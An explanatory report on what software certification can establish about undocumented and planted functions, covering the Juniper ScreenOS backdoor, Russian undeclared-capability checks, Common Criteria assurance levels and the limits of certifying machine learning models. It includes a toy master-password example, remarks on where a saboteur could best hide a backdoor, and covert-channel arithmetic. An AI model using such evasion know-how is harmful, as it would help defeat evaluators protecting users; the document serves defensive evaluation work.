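# What certification can establish about undocumented functions in software and machine learning models

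## What is an undocumented function, and what would a certificate of its absence say?

In software certification, an independent body examines a program and confirms in writing that it meets stated requirements. Most requirements concern what the program should do, such as encrypt traffic or refuse a wrong password. Some certification schemes also look for undocumented functions, which are anything a product can do that its documentation does not describe or describes wrongly.

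In a well-known example, the American company Juniper Networks announced in December 2015 that an internal review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. Part of that code was a master password. *CVE-2015-7755* (2015), an analysis of the login code by the security company Rapid7, found that anyone who connected remotely and typed a fixed string of twenty characters received full administrator rights, whatever username they gave. The string looked like the many templates for debugging messages in the ScreenOS code, presumably so that a reader would mistake it for one of them. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) traced the history through dozens of ScreenOS versions and concluded that someone had inserted the password by 2013, so it stayed in shipping products for at least two years.

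The Juniper password was a planted function, which is an undocumented function that someone adds on purpose and that runs only under certain conditions. The input or condition that activates a planted function is its trigger, here the twenty characters. For anyone who doesn't type them, the login program behaves as the manual describes.

Security researchers usually call a planted function like this a backdoor. In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon (2018) divide a backdoor into four parts: a source of input, a check for the trigger, a payload, and the privileged state the payload leads to. A backdoor needs all four to work. In ScreenOS, they were the remote login prompt, a comparison with the fixed string, a route around the normal password check, and an administrator session.

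Other definitions use different criteria. MITRE's *Hidden Functionality*, an entry in a widely used American catalogue of software weaknesses, covers functions that are absent from both the documentation and the specification (the statement of what the product should do) and that users cannot reach through any obvious command. Russian regulators use the term "undeclared capability". *Защита от несанкционированного доступа к информации*, by Russia's State Technical Commission, or Гостехкомиссия (1999), limits the term to undocumented functions whose use could breach the confidentiality, availability or integrity of data.

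### Three origins

An undocumented function can get into a program without malicious intent. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) collected 50 documented flaws and classified them partly by how they were introduced. According to a later taxonomy, *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms*, the scheme divides flaws into intentional and inadvertent, and intentional flaws into malicious and nonmalicious. Flaws of all three kinds can produce much the same result at the login prompt.

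The Juniper password belongs to the malicious kind. A login that Cisco disclosed in a July 2025 advisory was instead left over from development. It gave access to the root account, which has unlimited rights, in Unified Communications Manager, Cisco's software for running company telephone systems. Cisco had reserved the login for its own developers, and customers could neither change nor delete its fixed password. It was present only in a narrow range of limited-fix releases distributed by Cisco's support centre. Cisco found it in its own security testing and knew of no malicious use. Leftovers can also be jokes or conveniences. GCVE's *Hidden Functionality*, a longer version of the MITRE entry, lists hidden games and hard-coded support accounts alongside malicious code, and counts even the harmless ones as a risk because they give an attacker more to exploit.

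The third kind arises without anyone intending it. In January 2026, *GNU InetUtils Security Advisory* (Josefsson, 2026) reported that a free remote-login server passed text from the connecting user to the system's login program without checking it. The login program has an option to skip authentication, and it read text of a certain form as a request for that option. Each part did what its programmer meant it to do, but together they let a stranger log in as root. A change made in March 2015 created the combination, and nobody reported it for nearly eleven years.

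Distinguishing these origins using only the code is hard and sometimes impossible. Thomas and Francillon compare several views of the same system, including what the implementer intends, what the program actually does, and what the user expects. A backdoor appears in the first two but not the third, while an accident appears only in the actual program. To tell which one she has found, an analyst therefore needs evidence about the implementer, such as the source code's change log or the differences between successive versions. A manufacturer can often plausibly claim that a backdoor is a forgotten debugging aid.

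The origin of an undocumented function matters less for examining a product than for assigning blame, since the master password opens the firewall whatever its author intended. But origin does affect how hard the function is to find. Somebody at Cisco presumably knew about the developers' login, and internal records might have led an evaluator to it. Nobody had a record of the flaw in the remote-login server, and whoever planted the Juniper password took some trouble to disguise it.

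### The parties and their evidence

*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) defines an audit as testing whether a product, service or process meets certain requirements, and a certification as a third party's assurance that it does. Certification usually involves four parties. The developer makes the product and supplies evidence about it. The evaluator, a laboratory or auditor, examines both. The certifier reviews the evaluator's work and issues the certificate. The buyer relies on the certificate, generally without seeing the evidence.

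The arrangement exists because the party that pays to protect a system is often not the one that bears the loss if the protection fails, as *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a textbook chapter on security engineering, observes. For example, a firewall maker pays for code review, but a break-in harms its customers. The chapter distinguishes assurance, which is about whether the system will work, from evaluation, which is how you convince somebody else that it will.

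The developer's evidence takes a few standard forms. Documents describe what the product is for, how its designers built it and how to use it. Source code is the text that programmers write, which a tool called a compiler turns into the executable that the customer runs. Test records list the inputs tried, the expected results and the actual ones. Attestations are signed statements by the developer, a tool or a device that something is so. An evaluator who has only the finished product can do black-box testing, which means feeding it inputs and watching the outputs. If she also has the design documents and source code, she can do white-box testing and look in the code for a suspicious comparison, such as a check for a particular password, without having to guess the password.

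The assurance level, a step on a scale set by the certification scheme, determines how much evidence the developer must hand over and how closely the evaluator must study it. A low level might require a manual and some tests, while a high one might require the complete source code, an explanation of every part of it, or a mathematical proof. A higher level means that the evaluator has examined the product's claimed security features more closely, not that the product has more of them.

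### "Does what is documented" and "does nothing else"

A certificate could claim that a product does everything its documents describe, or that it does nothing beyond what they describe.

An evaluator can check the first claim item by item. If the manual promises that the firewall locks an account after five wrong passwords, she types five wrong passwords. The list of promises may be long, but it ends, and each item comes with its own test. (A promise such as "never stores passwords in readable form" is already closer to the second claim, since it covers everything the product might do.)

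Even a check that a documented function is present can fail. Checkoway and colleagues describe a second problem in ScreenOS, in the part that generates random numbers for encryption keys. Juniper stated publicly that the numbers came from a well-regarded generator, X9.31, and that a more doubtful one, Dual EC, only supplied its starting values. In the code, the loop that ran X9.31 shared a counter with the routine that fetched the starting values. The loop ran only if the counter was 31 or below, and the routine left it at 32. In the default configuration, X9.31 therefore never ran, and ScreenOS used the raw output of Dual EC instead. An accredited laboratory had evaluated ScreenOS under the US federal standards for cryptography, with X9.31 as its generator, and missed that the documented function was absent and an undocumented one had replaced it.

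An evaluator cannot check the second claim, "nothing else", against a list, because it covers every input the product could receive, in every order and every state, including those that no document mentions. A single counterexample, such as the twenty characters, refutes the claim, but no number of failed attempts to find one proves it. The claim also requires documents complete enough to settle what counts as "else". If the manual doesn't describe how the product handles damaged files, the evaluator cannot tell whether a given response to a damaged file is an extra function or an ordinary part of the job.

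The ScreenOS generator illustrates another reason testing is weak evidence here. In 2012 an intruder changed one of the constants inside Dual EC, apparently to predict its output and decrypt customers' traffic. The new output looked as random as the old to anyone without the matching secret number. The intruder also changed the answer that the product's built-in self-test expected, so the self-test still passed. Checkoway and colleagues conclude that no test or measurement of the output could have exposed the change.

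*System Evaluation and Assurance* describes a way to estimate how many errors an evaluator has missed. Someone deliberately inserts a hundred errors into the code, and a tester then searches it. If she finds seventy of them and seventy errors that nobody inserted, her success rate seems to be 70 per cent, so about thirty unknown errors should remain. This calculation assumes that the unknown errors are as easy to find as the inserted ones, and the chapter warns that reality is almost always worse. The assumption looks hopeless for planted functions, because somebody hid them with a tester in mind.

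### Why no general procedure can decide the question

No tool can correctly report, for every program, whether it contains functions beyond its specification. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property that concerns what a program computes, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it. Computing exactly what the specification allows is one such property.

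No tool can always tell whether a login program has a hidden entrance. For any program P, we can write a login program that accepts correct passwords as usual but, when given a wrong password of *n* characters, runs P for *n* steps. If P has stopped by then, the login program lets the user in. Otherwise, it refuses. Every login attempt ends, and if P never stops, the login program has no hidden entrance. But if P stops after a million steps, any wrong password of a million characters will work. A tool that could always detect a hidden entrance could therefore determine whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this.

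Testing every possible input is impractical, even though real products have limited memory and limit the length of a password, which makes it possible in principle. There are about 3.6 × 10³⁹ strings of twenty printable characters, and trying them all at a billion attempts per second would take around 10²³ years.

However, the theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs, so an evaluator may still be able to settle the question for a particular one. If a login routine is thirty lines long, an evaluator can list every path through it and show that each path to an open session passes through the password check. For larger programs, a tool may return "yes", "no" or "cannot tell", and a certifier can refuse a certificate whenever the result is "cannot tell". That puts the burden on developers to write programs that somebody can analyse. The ScreenOS generator was not such a program.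 Several experienced researchers overlooked the shared counter even though they already suspected a bug in the routine.

Mathematical proof is the strongest way to settle a particular case, but *System Evaluation and Assurance* notes that requiring proofs restricts the highest levels of evaluation to small and simple products, such as line encryption devices and smartcard operating systems. Proofs can contain errors, and people sometimes prove the wrong thing or start from an assumption that does not hold in use. A proof that a login routine has no hidden entrance would not cover a second route into the machine.

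### Products that nobody wrote line by line

All of this assumes that somebody wrote each function down. Brajovic and colleagues say the main difference between classic software and machine learning is that people specify the logic of classic software explicitly, whereas in machine learning they specify a framework and the rest comes from data.

The process runs roughly as follows. Developers choose the general form of the model, which is a long series of simple arithmetic operations containing many adjustable numbers. These numbers are the weights, and a large language model has billions of them. The developers then gather data, for instance photographs with labels, or a great deal of text. During training, a program feeds an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols,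 a weight *w* becomes

*w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *L* is the error, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this a very large number of times. What comes out is a set of weights, together with a fairly short piece of ordinary software that runs them.

An evaluator can read that software as she would any other, but she cannot read the weights that way. Although they determine what the model does with each input, no line among them corresponds to "translate this sentence" or "refuse this request", and programmers did not choose most of their values.

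Machine learning models are commonly documented with a model card, a standard summary that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. According to Brajovic and colleagues, its headings include the model's details and intended use, the training and evaluation data, the performance measures and results, ethical considerations, and caveats. A buyer can learn from the card what the model is for and how it did on certain tests, but not everything the model can do, because the developer has no complete list. A model intended to answer customers' questions may also be able to write computer code or imitate a particular author, and the developer may find this out only when somebody tries.

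More thorough documentation would help only up to a point. Brajovic and colleagues observe that developers often use machine learning because the problem is too complex for people to understand and formulate by hand. In those cases, nobody could have written the complete specification needed to claim that the model does nothing else.

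## How does Russia certify the absence of undeclared capabilities?

Russia requires certification for software that protects state secrets and other restricted information, and since 1999 the rules have included checks for undeclared capabilities. The State Technical Commission (Гостехкомиссия) set out these checks in a short guidance document. Its successor, the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), stopped certifying products against that document in 2019 and now uses newer rules. The 1999 checks are still worth studying in detail because they show step by step how an evaluator can compare a program with its documents and look for whatever they omit.

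Accredited laboratories act as evaluators in this scheme, certification bodies review their results, and FSTEC oversees both.

### What the 1999 document looks for

The 1999 definition of an undeclared capability covers only undocumented functions that could harm data. A hidden game would count if it could crash a firewall, because a crash can make data unavailable, but not if it only draws on the screen. A developer can also take a dangerous function out of the definition by documenting it. For example, a master password is not an undeclared capability if the administrator's manual accurately describes it.

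The document's main example is planted functions, but none of its checks depends on intent. An evaluator would treat a forgotten debugging login the same way as a saboteur's.

In these checks, a functional object is any piece of a program that carries out a complete step of its algorithm, such as a procedure or a single branch. An information object is a piece that holds data, such as a variable or a file. A route is a sequence of functional objects that the algorithm allows, and an actual route is the sequence that runs for a particular input. A route is critical if running it might violate the rules for handling data, with nothing to prevent the violation.

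The document covers software for protecting information, including protective parts of operating systems and applications, but not cryptographic software. It would therefore have applied to the login program in a firewall like Juniper's, but probably not to the random number generator used to make its encryption keys.

### The four levels of control

The levels run from 4, the least demanding, to 1. Level 4 is enough for software that protects confidential information, level 3 for information marked secret, level 2 for top secret, and level 1 for "of special importance", the highest marking.

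At level 4, the developer submits a list of components, descriptions of the program and its use, and the source code. The program description includes a checksum for every file, which is a short number computed from the file's contents that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. The evaluator recomputes the checksums to confirm that she has the files the documents describe. She then looks for missing or unused source files and checks that the source code matches the executable.

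*Методы оценки несоответствия средств защиты информации* (Markov, Tsirlov and Barabanov, 2012), a handbook from the Moscow testing laboratory Echelon, describes how to certify that software has no undeclared capabilities. The evaluator compiles the submitted source and compares the result with the program that the developer ships. If the two files differ, she can still accept them as equivalent if their code and data sections are identical, although even this can be difficult to achieve. Certification at level 4 does not require her to read the code.

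Level 3 adds an explanatory note in which the developer describes the purpose of each component, the variables and the algorithms. The evaluator now searches for redundant source code at the level of individual procedures, the named blocks that make up a program. She maps which procedures call which others and which share data. She also lists the variables and other objects that hold the data, and the routes through the program, procedure by procedure.

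The laboratory then has to run the program. In the method Markov and colleagues describe, it inserts probes, small instructions that record when a procedure runs, into the source code. It rebuilds and runs the program, then compares the recorded routes with the list from the source. If a recorded route is not on the list, the static analysis missed it. A procedure that no route can reach is also suspicious, since the program does not seem to need it.

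At level 2, the evaluator does the same for branches, the alternative paths that a condition such as "if the password is correct" creates inside a procedure. She also searches the source code for potentially dangerous constructs, analyses the critical routes, and draws flowcharts from the code and compares them with the algorithms in the explanatory note.

Markov and colleagues consider the search for dangerous constructs the most important requirement in the document because it directly affects security. When they wrote, no regulation specified what the database of constructs had to contain, so laboratories could draw on public catalogues such as MITRE's. To catch planted functions, they add patterns typical of triggers, such as code that reads the date, counts how often a program uses a resource, or looks up a system setting. For the critical routes, an expert chooses which data to follow.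 The handbook suggests passwords, licences and database access, as well as any route that contains a dangerous construct.

Level 1 adds the use of certified compilers to ensure that the executable matches the source, and a semantic search for dangerous constructs. The level 2 search is syntactic, which means it looks for certain strings of text or symbols. A semantic search first builds a model of the program's structure, usually a tree, which it can use to work out a variable's type or where a piece of data came from. Markov and colleagues say that syntactic search is quick and easy to set up but not very effective against complex planted functions.

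### A master password at each level

Suppose the documents state that a login procedure converts the password into a scrambled form called a hash, compares it with the hash on file for that user, and opens a session if they match. The source code reads as follows:

```
login(name, password):
    entered  = hash(password)
    expected = stored_hash(name)
    if password == "mK4%tv9":
        open_session(administrator)
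    else if entered == expected:
        open_session(name)
    else:
        refuse()
```

The first condition is the planted function, and the documents do not mention it.

A master password in the login file would pass every check at level 4. The file belongs in the product, so it is not redundant. Its checksum is correct because the developer computed it with the password already in place. The source matches the executable because both contain the extra branch. The evaluator has the source code for that branch, but none of the checks would lead her to it.

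Level 3 would probably miss it too. The login procedure is necessary, and the explanatory note describes it. With either kind of password, a successful login calls `hash`, `stored_hash` and `open_session` in that order, so the list of routes contains nothing odd. The test runs use ordinary passwords and produce the same sequence. If the programmer had skipped the hash for the master password, the list would have included a route that opened a session without calling `hash`, and an alert evaluator might have asked why.

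Several level 2 checks point to the branch. It appears in the list from the source, but no test with ordinary passwords enters it. A search for hard-coded passwords, which looks for fixed text in code that checks credentials, would probably flag the comparison. If the expert has chosen to trace passwords, the critical routes lead to this procedure. The flowchart then shows two ways into an open session, but the explanatory note describes only one.

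Each of these checks can fail. In a large product, ordinary tests leave many branches unrun, such as those that handle a full disk or a broken connection, and the document sets no limit on how many may remain unrun. The flowchart comparison works only if the explanatory note is precise. If the developer wrote that the procedure "checks the password and opens a session", both branches fit the description.

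At level 1, the semantic search might find the master password even if the programmer had split it into pieces and stored them far from the login procedure. The certified compiler would make no difference in this example, because the planted function is in the source code.

Small changes to the design affect which check is useful:

| Form of the master password | Check most likely to expose it |
|---|---|
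| In the shipped executable but not in the submitted source | Source-to-executable match, from level 4 |
| Inserted by the compiler during every build | Certified compiler, at level 1 |
| In a separate procedure, such as `debug_login` | List of procedures compared with the explanatory note, from level 3 |
| As a second condition in the ordinary test ("if the hashes match *or* the password is …") | Search for dangerous constructs or flowchart, from level 2, since there may be no extra branch to list |
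| As a fixed hash, so that no readable password appears in the source | Branch list or flowchart, from level 2, and possibly semantic search at level 1 |

These checks are less suited to finding accidental flaws. The flaw in the GNU remote-login server came from two programs that each worked as intended, so comparing each with its own description might well have revealed nothing. Finding it requires asking what an attacker could do with the two programs together.

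The older Russian documents, including the one from 1999, did not require a search for vulnerabilities, and only "zealots" carried one out, according to Barabanov, Markov and Tsirlov in *Russian IT Security Certification Scheme*, a conference paper with figures up to 2013.

### Trust levels under Order 76

Mandatory certification against the 1999 document ended on 1 June 2019, according to the university manual *Выявление уязвимостей и недекларированных возможностей в программном обеспечении* (Begaev, Kashin and colleagues, 2020). Two sets of rules replaced the document. One defines trust levels, which determine what a developer must document and what a laboratory must test. The other describes how to search for vulnerabilities and undeclared capabilities.

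FSTEC set the trust levels in Order 131 of 2018 and replaced that order with Order 76 of June 2020, most of which took effect on 1 January 2021. Order 76 has six levels, with 6 the lowest. The public extract covers levels 6 to 4, which apply to products for critical infrastructure, government information systems, industrial control systems and personal data. Levels 3 to 1 are for state secrets.

At every level in the extract, the developer must write a functional specification that lists all the product's functions, not only the security functions, and describes how to use each interface. Level 5 adds the actions possible through each security interface and the error messages, and level 4 adds more detail about the hardware. The list of functions considerably helps an evaluator look for undocumented ones, because she can compare the product with it. But the developer writes the list, so a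 developer who hides a function will leave it out.

The developer must supply source code from level 5 upwards, except for third-party software that neither performs nor affects security functions. If information about a third-party component is missing, the developer must build in protection against its possible vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. The order also allows reverse engineering, which means working out how a component functions from the finished program.

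The exception is reasonable in practice, since few developers have the source code of everything they use, but it requires a judgment that may be hard to make without the source. For example, a library that draws charts for a firewall has no intended security role, but if it runs with the same rights as the login program, a function planted in it could also open a session.

Level 4 adds a formal security model for products that control access or filter information flows. The developer states the rules, such as who may read which files, and conditions that show the product is enforcing them. The developer then proves mathematically that the conditions hold, in a language that lets others check the proof independently. The developer only has to explain informally how these conditions relate to the product's actual modes of operation. A developer might therefore correctly prove that nobody can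 read a file without a valid session, even if a master password gave an intruder a valid session.

Another addition at level 4 is covert-channel analysis. A covert channel is a way of passing information through something that its designers did not intend for communication. Imagine that a program may send status messages out of a protected network but may not send files. If each message contains an unused bit, the program can set that bit to 0 or 1 and spell out a secret. With *b* hidden bits per message and *r* messages per second, the channel carries up to

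*C* = *b* · *r*

bits per second. One bit in each of 1,000 messages per second would be enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key in about a quarter of a second.

The analysis must identify covert channels, estimate their capacity, and describe the most dangerous way to use each one. It must also record its assumptions, such as processor speed, and set requirements for limiting or monitoring the channels where the product will operate. The level 4 requirement covers channels that hide information in stored data, so it doesn't cover a program that signals by varying the time between messages. According to slides by Dmitry Shevtsov, a senior FSTEC official, Order 131 required covert-channel analysis from level 5, so the regulator has since narrowed the requirement.

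Order 76 also requires developers to keep looking for vulnerabilities and undeclared capabilities after the product goes on sale, in case certification missed any. At level 5, they have 72 hours from discovering a defect to warn customers and suggest temporary protection, and 60 days to correct or neutralise it. At level 4, the deadline for the warning is 48 hours.

### The method for finding undeclared capabilities

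FSTEC approved the accompanying detection method on 11 February 2019, and laboratories began using it in June of that year. FSTEC approved a new edition on 25 December 2020, according to its notice of February 2021. That edition may no longer apply unchanged in 2026. This account follows the 2019 edition as Begaev and colleagues describe it.

The method has three stages. First, the evaluator studies the documents and other sources, including the developer's website, published research and user forums, and sets up the product on a test bench. The evaluator then examines the product and, in the third stage, makes a written record of the conditions and results of each test. The depth of the examination depends on the product's trust level.

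The examination combines four kinds of analysis:

- In expert analysis, the evaluator studies the product's design, looks up known vulnerabilities in it and in similar products, and tries to exploit them.
- In static analysis, tools examine the code without running it. They look for dangerous patterns, follow data through the program and, in some cases, help to prove that a certain class of error is absent.
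- In dynamic analysis, the evaluator runs the product. She records which code is executed and uses fuzzing, which means feeding the program large amounts of malformed, unexpected or random input and watching for failures.
- In manual analysis, a person reads code that the other analyses did not touch, as well as code that modifies itself or is in a different programming language from the one declared.

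This is much closer to how an attacker works than the 1999 checks were, and it should be better at catching accidental flaws. Its advantage for finding planted functions is less clear. Fuzzing would be unlikely to produce the seven-character master password above, since there are about 7 × 10¹³ possibilities. Even if it did, the program would open a session normally instead of crashing, so the fuzzer might not detect anything unusual.

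Manual analysis is more promising. If laboratories take "did not touch" to include any branch that never ran during testing, somebody has to read the line with the master password. But the line may go unread if they count a branch as touched once a static analysis tool has scanned it.

Begaev and colleagues list Rice's theorem among the drawbacks of static analysis and state that no analyser finds every error without raising false alarms. They recommend using several analysers from different makers and advise laboratories to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer real errors, whereas a developer in the middle of a project might prefer the opposite.

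### What one laboratory found

In *Statistics of software vulnerability detection in certification testing*, Barabanov, Markov and Tsirlov (2018) report on 76 products that their own laboratory, Echelon, tested in 2016 and 2017. Echelon's experts found 81 vulnerabilities in 26 of the products, about a third. The developers confirmed all 81 vulnerabilities and took three weeks on average to fix each one.

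Most of these were ordinary programming errors, such as web pages that accept malicious text from a user. But the paper also says that software can contain planted functions, such as built-in accounts and master passwords, disguised as debugging tools. It does not say how many were found, or how planted functions were distinguished from ones that someone forgot to remove.

The experts listed suspected vulnerabilities for each product and then tested whether they were real. Most of the confirmed vulnerabilities were first suspected from the product's documents and known problems in similar products, rather than from a search of the source code. This is good evidence that reading documents and knowing common problems help experts find vulnerabilities. It gives less reason to expect that these methods would find planted functions, which the documents omit and which may not resemble anything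 in another product.

Barabanov and colleagues also reviewed 33 reports from the same period published by NIAP, the body that runs the American certification scheme. The laboratories always searched public databases for known vulnerabilities, but only half of the evaluations included additional penetration tests, in which the tester tries to break in. Most of those evaluations used standard tests, such as scanning for open network ports. Only one report described penetration tests based on an analysis of the developer's evidence. Barabanov and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the fact that the American scheme did not require developers to provide source code.

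The comparison has weaknesses. It sets one Russian laboratory's internal records against summaries that American laboratories wrote for publication. Of the 33 American reports, 28 concerned network devices, while the Russian sample was more varied. Echelon's chief executive, executive director and head of certification wrote the paper, and their static analysis tool was an Echelon product, so they had an interest in showing that Russian certification finds problems.

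The figures are also about ten years old and predate the 2019 method. More importantly, they count only what the laboratory found. Nobody knows how many undeclared capabilities remained in the 76 products, so the study gives no rate of missed functions. The laboratory may have overlooked something in the 50 products without a reported vulnerability.

### Objections and replies

Critics of the Russian scheme have objected to its cost, its tools and its reliance on source code. The objection to cost is the least disputed. Markov and colleagues themselves call the check for undeclared capabilities the most problematic and laborious kind of certification test. They also note that testing time in general grows exponentially with the number of factors. A product with ten settings and five values for each has 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, combinations. Barabanov and colleagues, in their conference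 paper, expected the newer rules to raise costs further for Russian developers and drive some laboratories out of the work.

Their handbook recommends combining tests, automating them, and checking only a sample. The 2018 study adds that developers could have found most of the vulnerabilities earlier by reviewing the design and running static analysis. Both approaches seem right for ordinary errors. When the concern is planted functions, however, sampling is risky because a saboteur needs only one place that nobody checks, and internal review is unreliable because a developer who planted a function will not report it.

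Mironov and Kulikov (2015), in *Анализ потенциальных возможностей методов тестирования программного обеспечения без использования исходных текстов*, argue that the methods in the 1999 document had proved ineffective in practice. They particularly object that the search for dangerous constructs, which they consider useful, was compulsory only from level 2, so products that protected ordinary confidential information did not undergo it. The master-password example supports them on this point. The 2019 method partly addresses their criticism, since it includes static analysis, fuzzing and penetration tests. Russia has also continued to update related standards. Belevantsev (2025) lists a 2024 version of the national standard on secure software development and standards from the same year on static analysis and safe compilation.

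Mironov and Kulikov also complain that the 1999 document made source code compulsory. Developers worry that handing it over could expose their intellectual property, which Mironov and Kulikov think is why foreign companies rarely sought Russian certification. They propose testing without source code as an alternative. To compare the two, they put 28 flaws into a 10,000-line chat program and searched for them both ways. The search without source code included disassembly, which translates the executable into a form an expert can read with some effort.

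| Type of flaw | Number inserted | Found with source | Found without source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic bombs (harmful code that waits for a condition) | 5 | 5 in 40 hours | 2 in 150 hours |
| Undeclared input parameters | 3 | 3 in 20 hours | 3 in 10 hours |
| Weaknesses in security functions | 3 | 3 in 40 hours | 3 in 20 hours |
| Covert channels | 1 | 1 in 40 hours | 0 in 200 hours |
| All 11 types | 28 | 28 | 21 |

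According to the paper, testing without source code is good enough for finding planted functions. It did well on some types of flaw and was sometimes faster. But the results for logic bombs, which most resemble a hidden trigger, suggest a more cautious conclusion, because the testing missed three of the five after nearly four times as many hours.

The experiment was probably also easier than real certification. The testers stopped looking for a type of flaw once they had found every example, so they must have known how many there were. The program was small, and the two planted functions that the article prints are triggered by the option "-bp" and the command "del", which are much shorter than the twenty characters that opened Juniper's firewalls.

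FSTEC has since moved partly toward what Mironov and Kulikov wanted. Order 76 does not require source code at level 6, and the detection method lets evaluators work from code they recover from the executable. Barabanov and colleagues had hoped for a different solution because they saw more and more leading foreign companies giving Russian laboratories access to their source code. Their later study found that foreign developers mostly refused to give this access.

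Updates further complicate certification. Mironov and Kulikov note that changing an executable invalidated the certificate under the older rules, and that no document explained when the developer needed a full recertification and when checking the changed parts was enough. Order 76 requires tests of a corrected product to check that the changes have not introduced new vulnerabilities. It makes the company that applied for the certificate responsible for these tests, together with the developer and manufacturer. A developer who used an update to plant a function would therefore share responsibility for testing that update.

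## What do the Common Criteria levels establish about functions outside the documents?

Many other countries certify security products under the Common Criteria, whose latest major revision is Common Criteria (2022). ISO also publishes them as ISO/IEC 15408. The Russian checks of 1999 started from the complete source code to find anything the documents left out. A Common Criteria evaluator instead starts from a list of security claims and concentrates on the parts of the product that carry them out.

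The developer makes these claims in the security target. The testing laboratory atsec (2024) explains that an evaluation checks a product against the requirements in its own security target. A firewall's security target might list the threats, require the firewall to block certain traffic and to lock an account after five wrong passwords, and state the assurance level. If it contains no requirement about what the firewall sends to its manufacturer, the evaluator has nothing to judge those messages against.

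The Common Criteria have seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. ISO issued a second edition of the part that defines them, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), in April 2026. According to the distributor iTeh Standards, the new edition keeps all seven. The details below follow the 2022 text.

### What each level adds

Each level is a package of components, and a higher number means a more demanding version of the same component. These are the ones that matter most for hidden functions:

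| Evidence or activity | EAL1 | EAL2 | EAL3 | EAL4 | EAL5 | EAL6 | EAL7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional specification (ADV_FSP) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Security architecture (ADV_ARC) | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Design description (ADV_TDS) | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Source code (ADV_IMP) | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Formal security model (ADV_SPM) | – | – | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |
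| Test coverage of interfaces (ATE_COV) | – | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Test depth (ATE_DPT) | – | – | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Evaluator's own tests (ATE_IND) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

A developer may add components to a level but not remove any. A plus sign, as in "EAL5+", marks an addition.

The functional specification lists the interfaces through which something outside can reach the security functions, such as a login prompt, a network port or a configuration file. The *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the Common Criteria handbook for evaluators, explains how closely an evaluator must check this list. At EAL1, she has little to compare it with and only confirms that the descriptions seem plausible. At EAL3, the developer must also summarise each interface's actions that do not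 enforce security, which helps the evaluator notice any that are in the wrong category. At EAL4, the developer must describe every action at every interface. The evaluator must search the design and user documents for interfaces missing from the list, and check down to the lowest level of the design, or in the source code, that there are no others.

That search is the closest the levels come to looking for undocumented functions. It could well catch a forgotten network port that opens an administrator's console. A master password is harder to catch this way because it works at the ordinary login prompt and needs no interface of its own. To find one, the evaluator would have to notice an action in the source code or the design that the functional specification omits. EAL5 adds a comparison of error messages with the source code, and the developer must justify any message that no interface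 can produce. The comparison might expose leftover code, but a successful login with a master password produces no error message.

From EAL4 the developer must make the source code of the security functions available, though the evaluator reads only a sample. The Common Criteria methodology says that examining all of it is probably impractical in almost all cases and would most likely give no more assurance than a well-chosen sample. At EAL6 and EAL7 the developer must map the entire source code of the security functions to the design.

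Sampling works much better for habitual mistakes than for a single planted function. Suppose an evaluator reads a fraction *f* of the modules, chosen at random, and the same mistake occurs in *n* of them. Her chance of reading at least one affected module is roughly

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If an evaluator reads a tenth of the modules, chosen at random, she has an 88 per cent chance of coming across a mistake that a careless programmer made in twenty of them, but only a 10 per cent chance of coming across a function planted in one. In practice, her choice isn't random, because the methodology encourages her to pick the code that matters most for her other work. She would probably read the login module, so a saboteur would do better to plant the function in a module that looks unimportant.

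EAL3 and higher levels require tests of every interface to the security functions, and EAL5 and higher also require tests of every module. At EAL7 the evaluator confirms all of the developer's test results instead of a selection. None of these requirements calls for a test of every branch in the code. The tests also follow the functional specification, so nobody writes one for a function that the specification omits.

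Vulnerability analysis is more open-ended. At EAL1 the evaluator searches public sources for known weaknesses and tries some attacks. From EAL2 she also uses the developer's documents to look for new weaknesses in the product, and from EAL4 she uses the source code as well. The product must withstand attackers with "basic" potential at EAL2 and EAL3, "enhanced-basic" at EAL4, "moderate" at EAL5 and "high" at EAL6 and EAL7.

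These words stand for ranges of points. An evaluator gives an attack points for what it requires, such as time, expertise and equipment. For smart cards, GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure chips, gives the ranges as 16–20 for basic, 21–24 for enhanced-basic, 25–30 for moderate and 31 or more for high. A card resists "high" attackers if even the easiest successful attack on it scores at least 31 points.

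This scale is a poor guide to planted functions, because the effort needed to exploit one depends heavily on whether the attacker knows a secret. An evaluator who didn't know the master password in Juniper's firewalls could reasonably conclude that guessing it posed no threat, but anyone who had it could log in within seconds.

### Functions with no security role

Products contain many functions that do not enforce security, and the developer does not have to document these in as much depth as the functions that do. From EAL2, the developer instead writes a description of the security architecture, which argues that nobody can tamper with the security functions or get around them. If the product includes a game, for example, the Common Criteria methodology requires an explanation of why the game cannot affect security (work unit ADV_ARC.1-5), but not an account of everything the game does.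 For an interface that only displays the time, the developer must argue that it cannot manipulate any protected resource.

The architecture description therefore makes a limited "nothing else" claim, that nothing else in the product defeats the declared security functions. According to the methodology, this claim is hard to evaluate because it is "more difficult to check for the absence of functionality than for its presence".

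Even a correct argument of this kind does not cover every harmful function. For example, a firewall might secretly report its customers' network addresses to the manufacturer. If the security target contains no requirement about outgoing information, this function does not bypass any of the target's requirements. Under the Russian definition, it would be an undeclared capability because it breaches the confidentiality of data.

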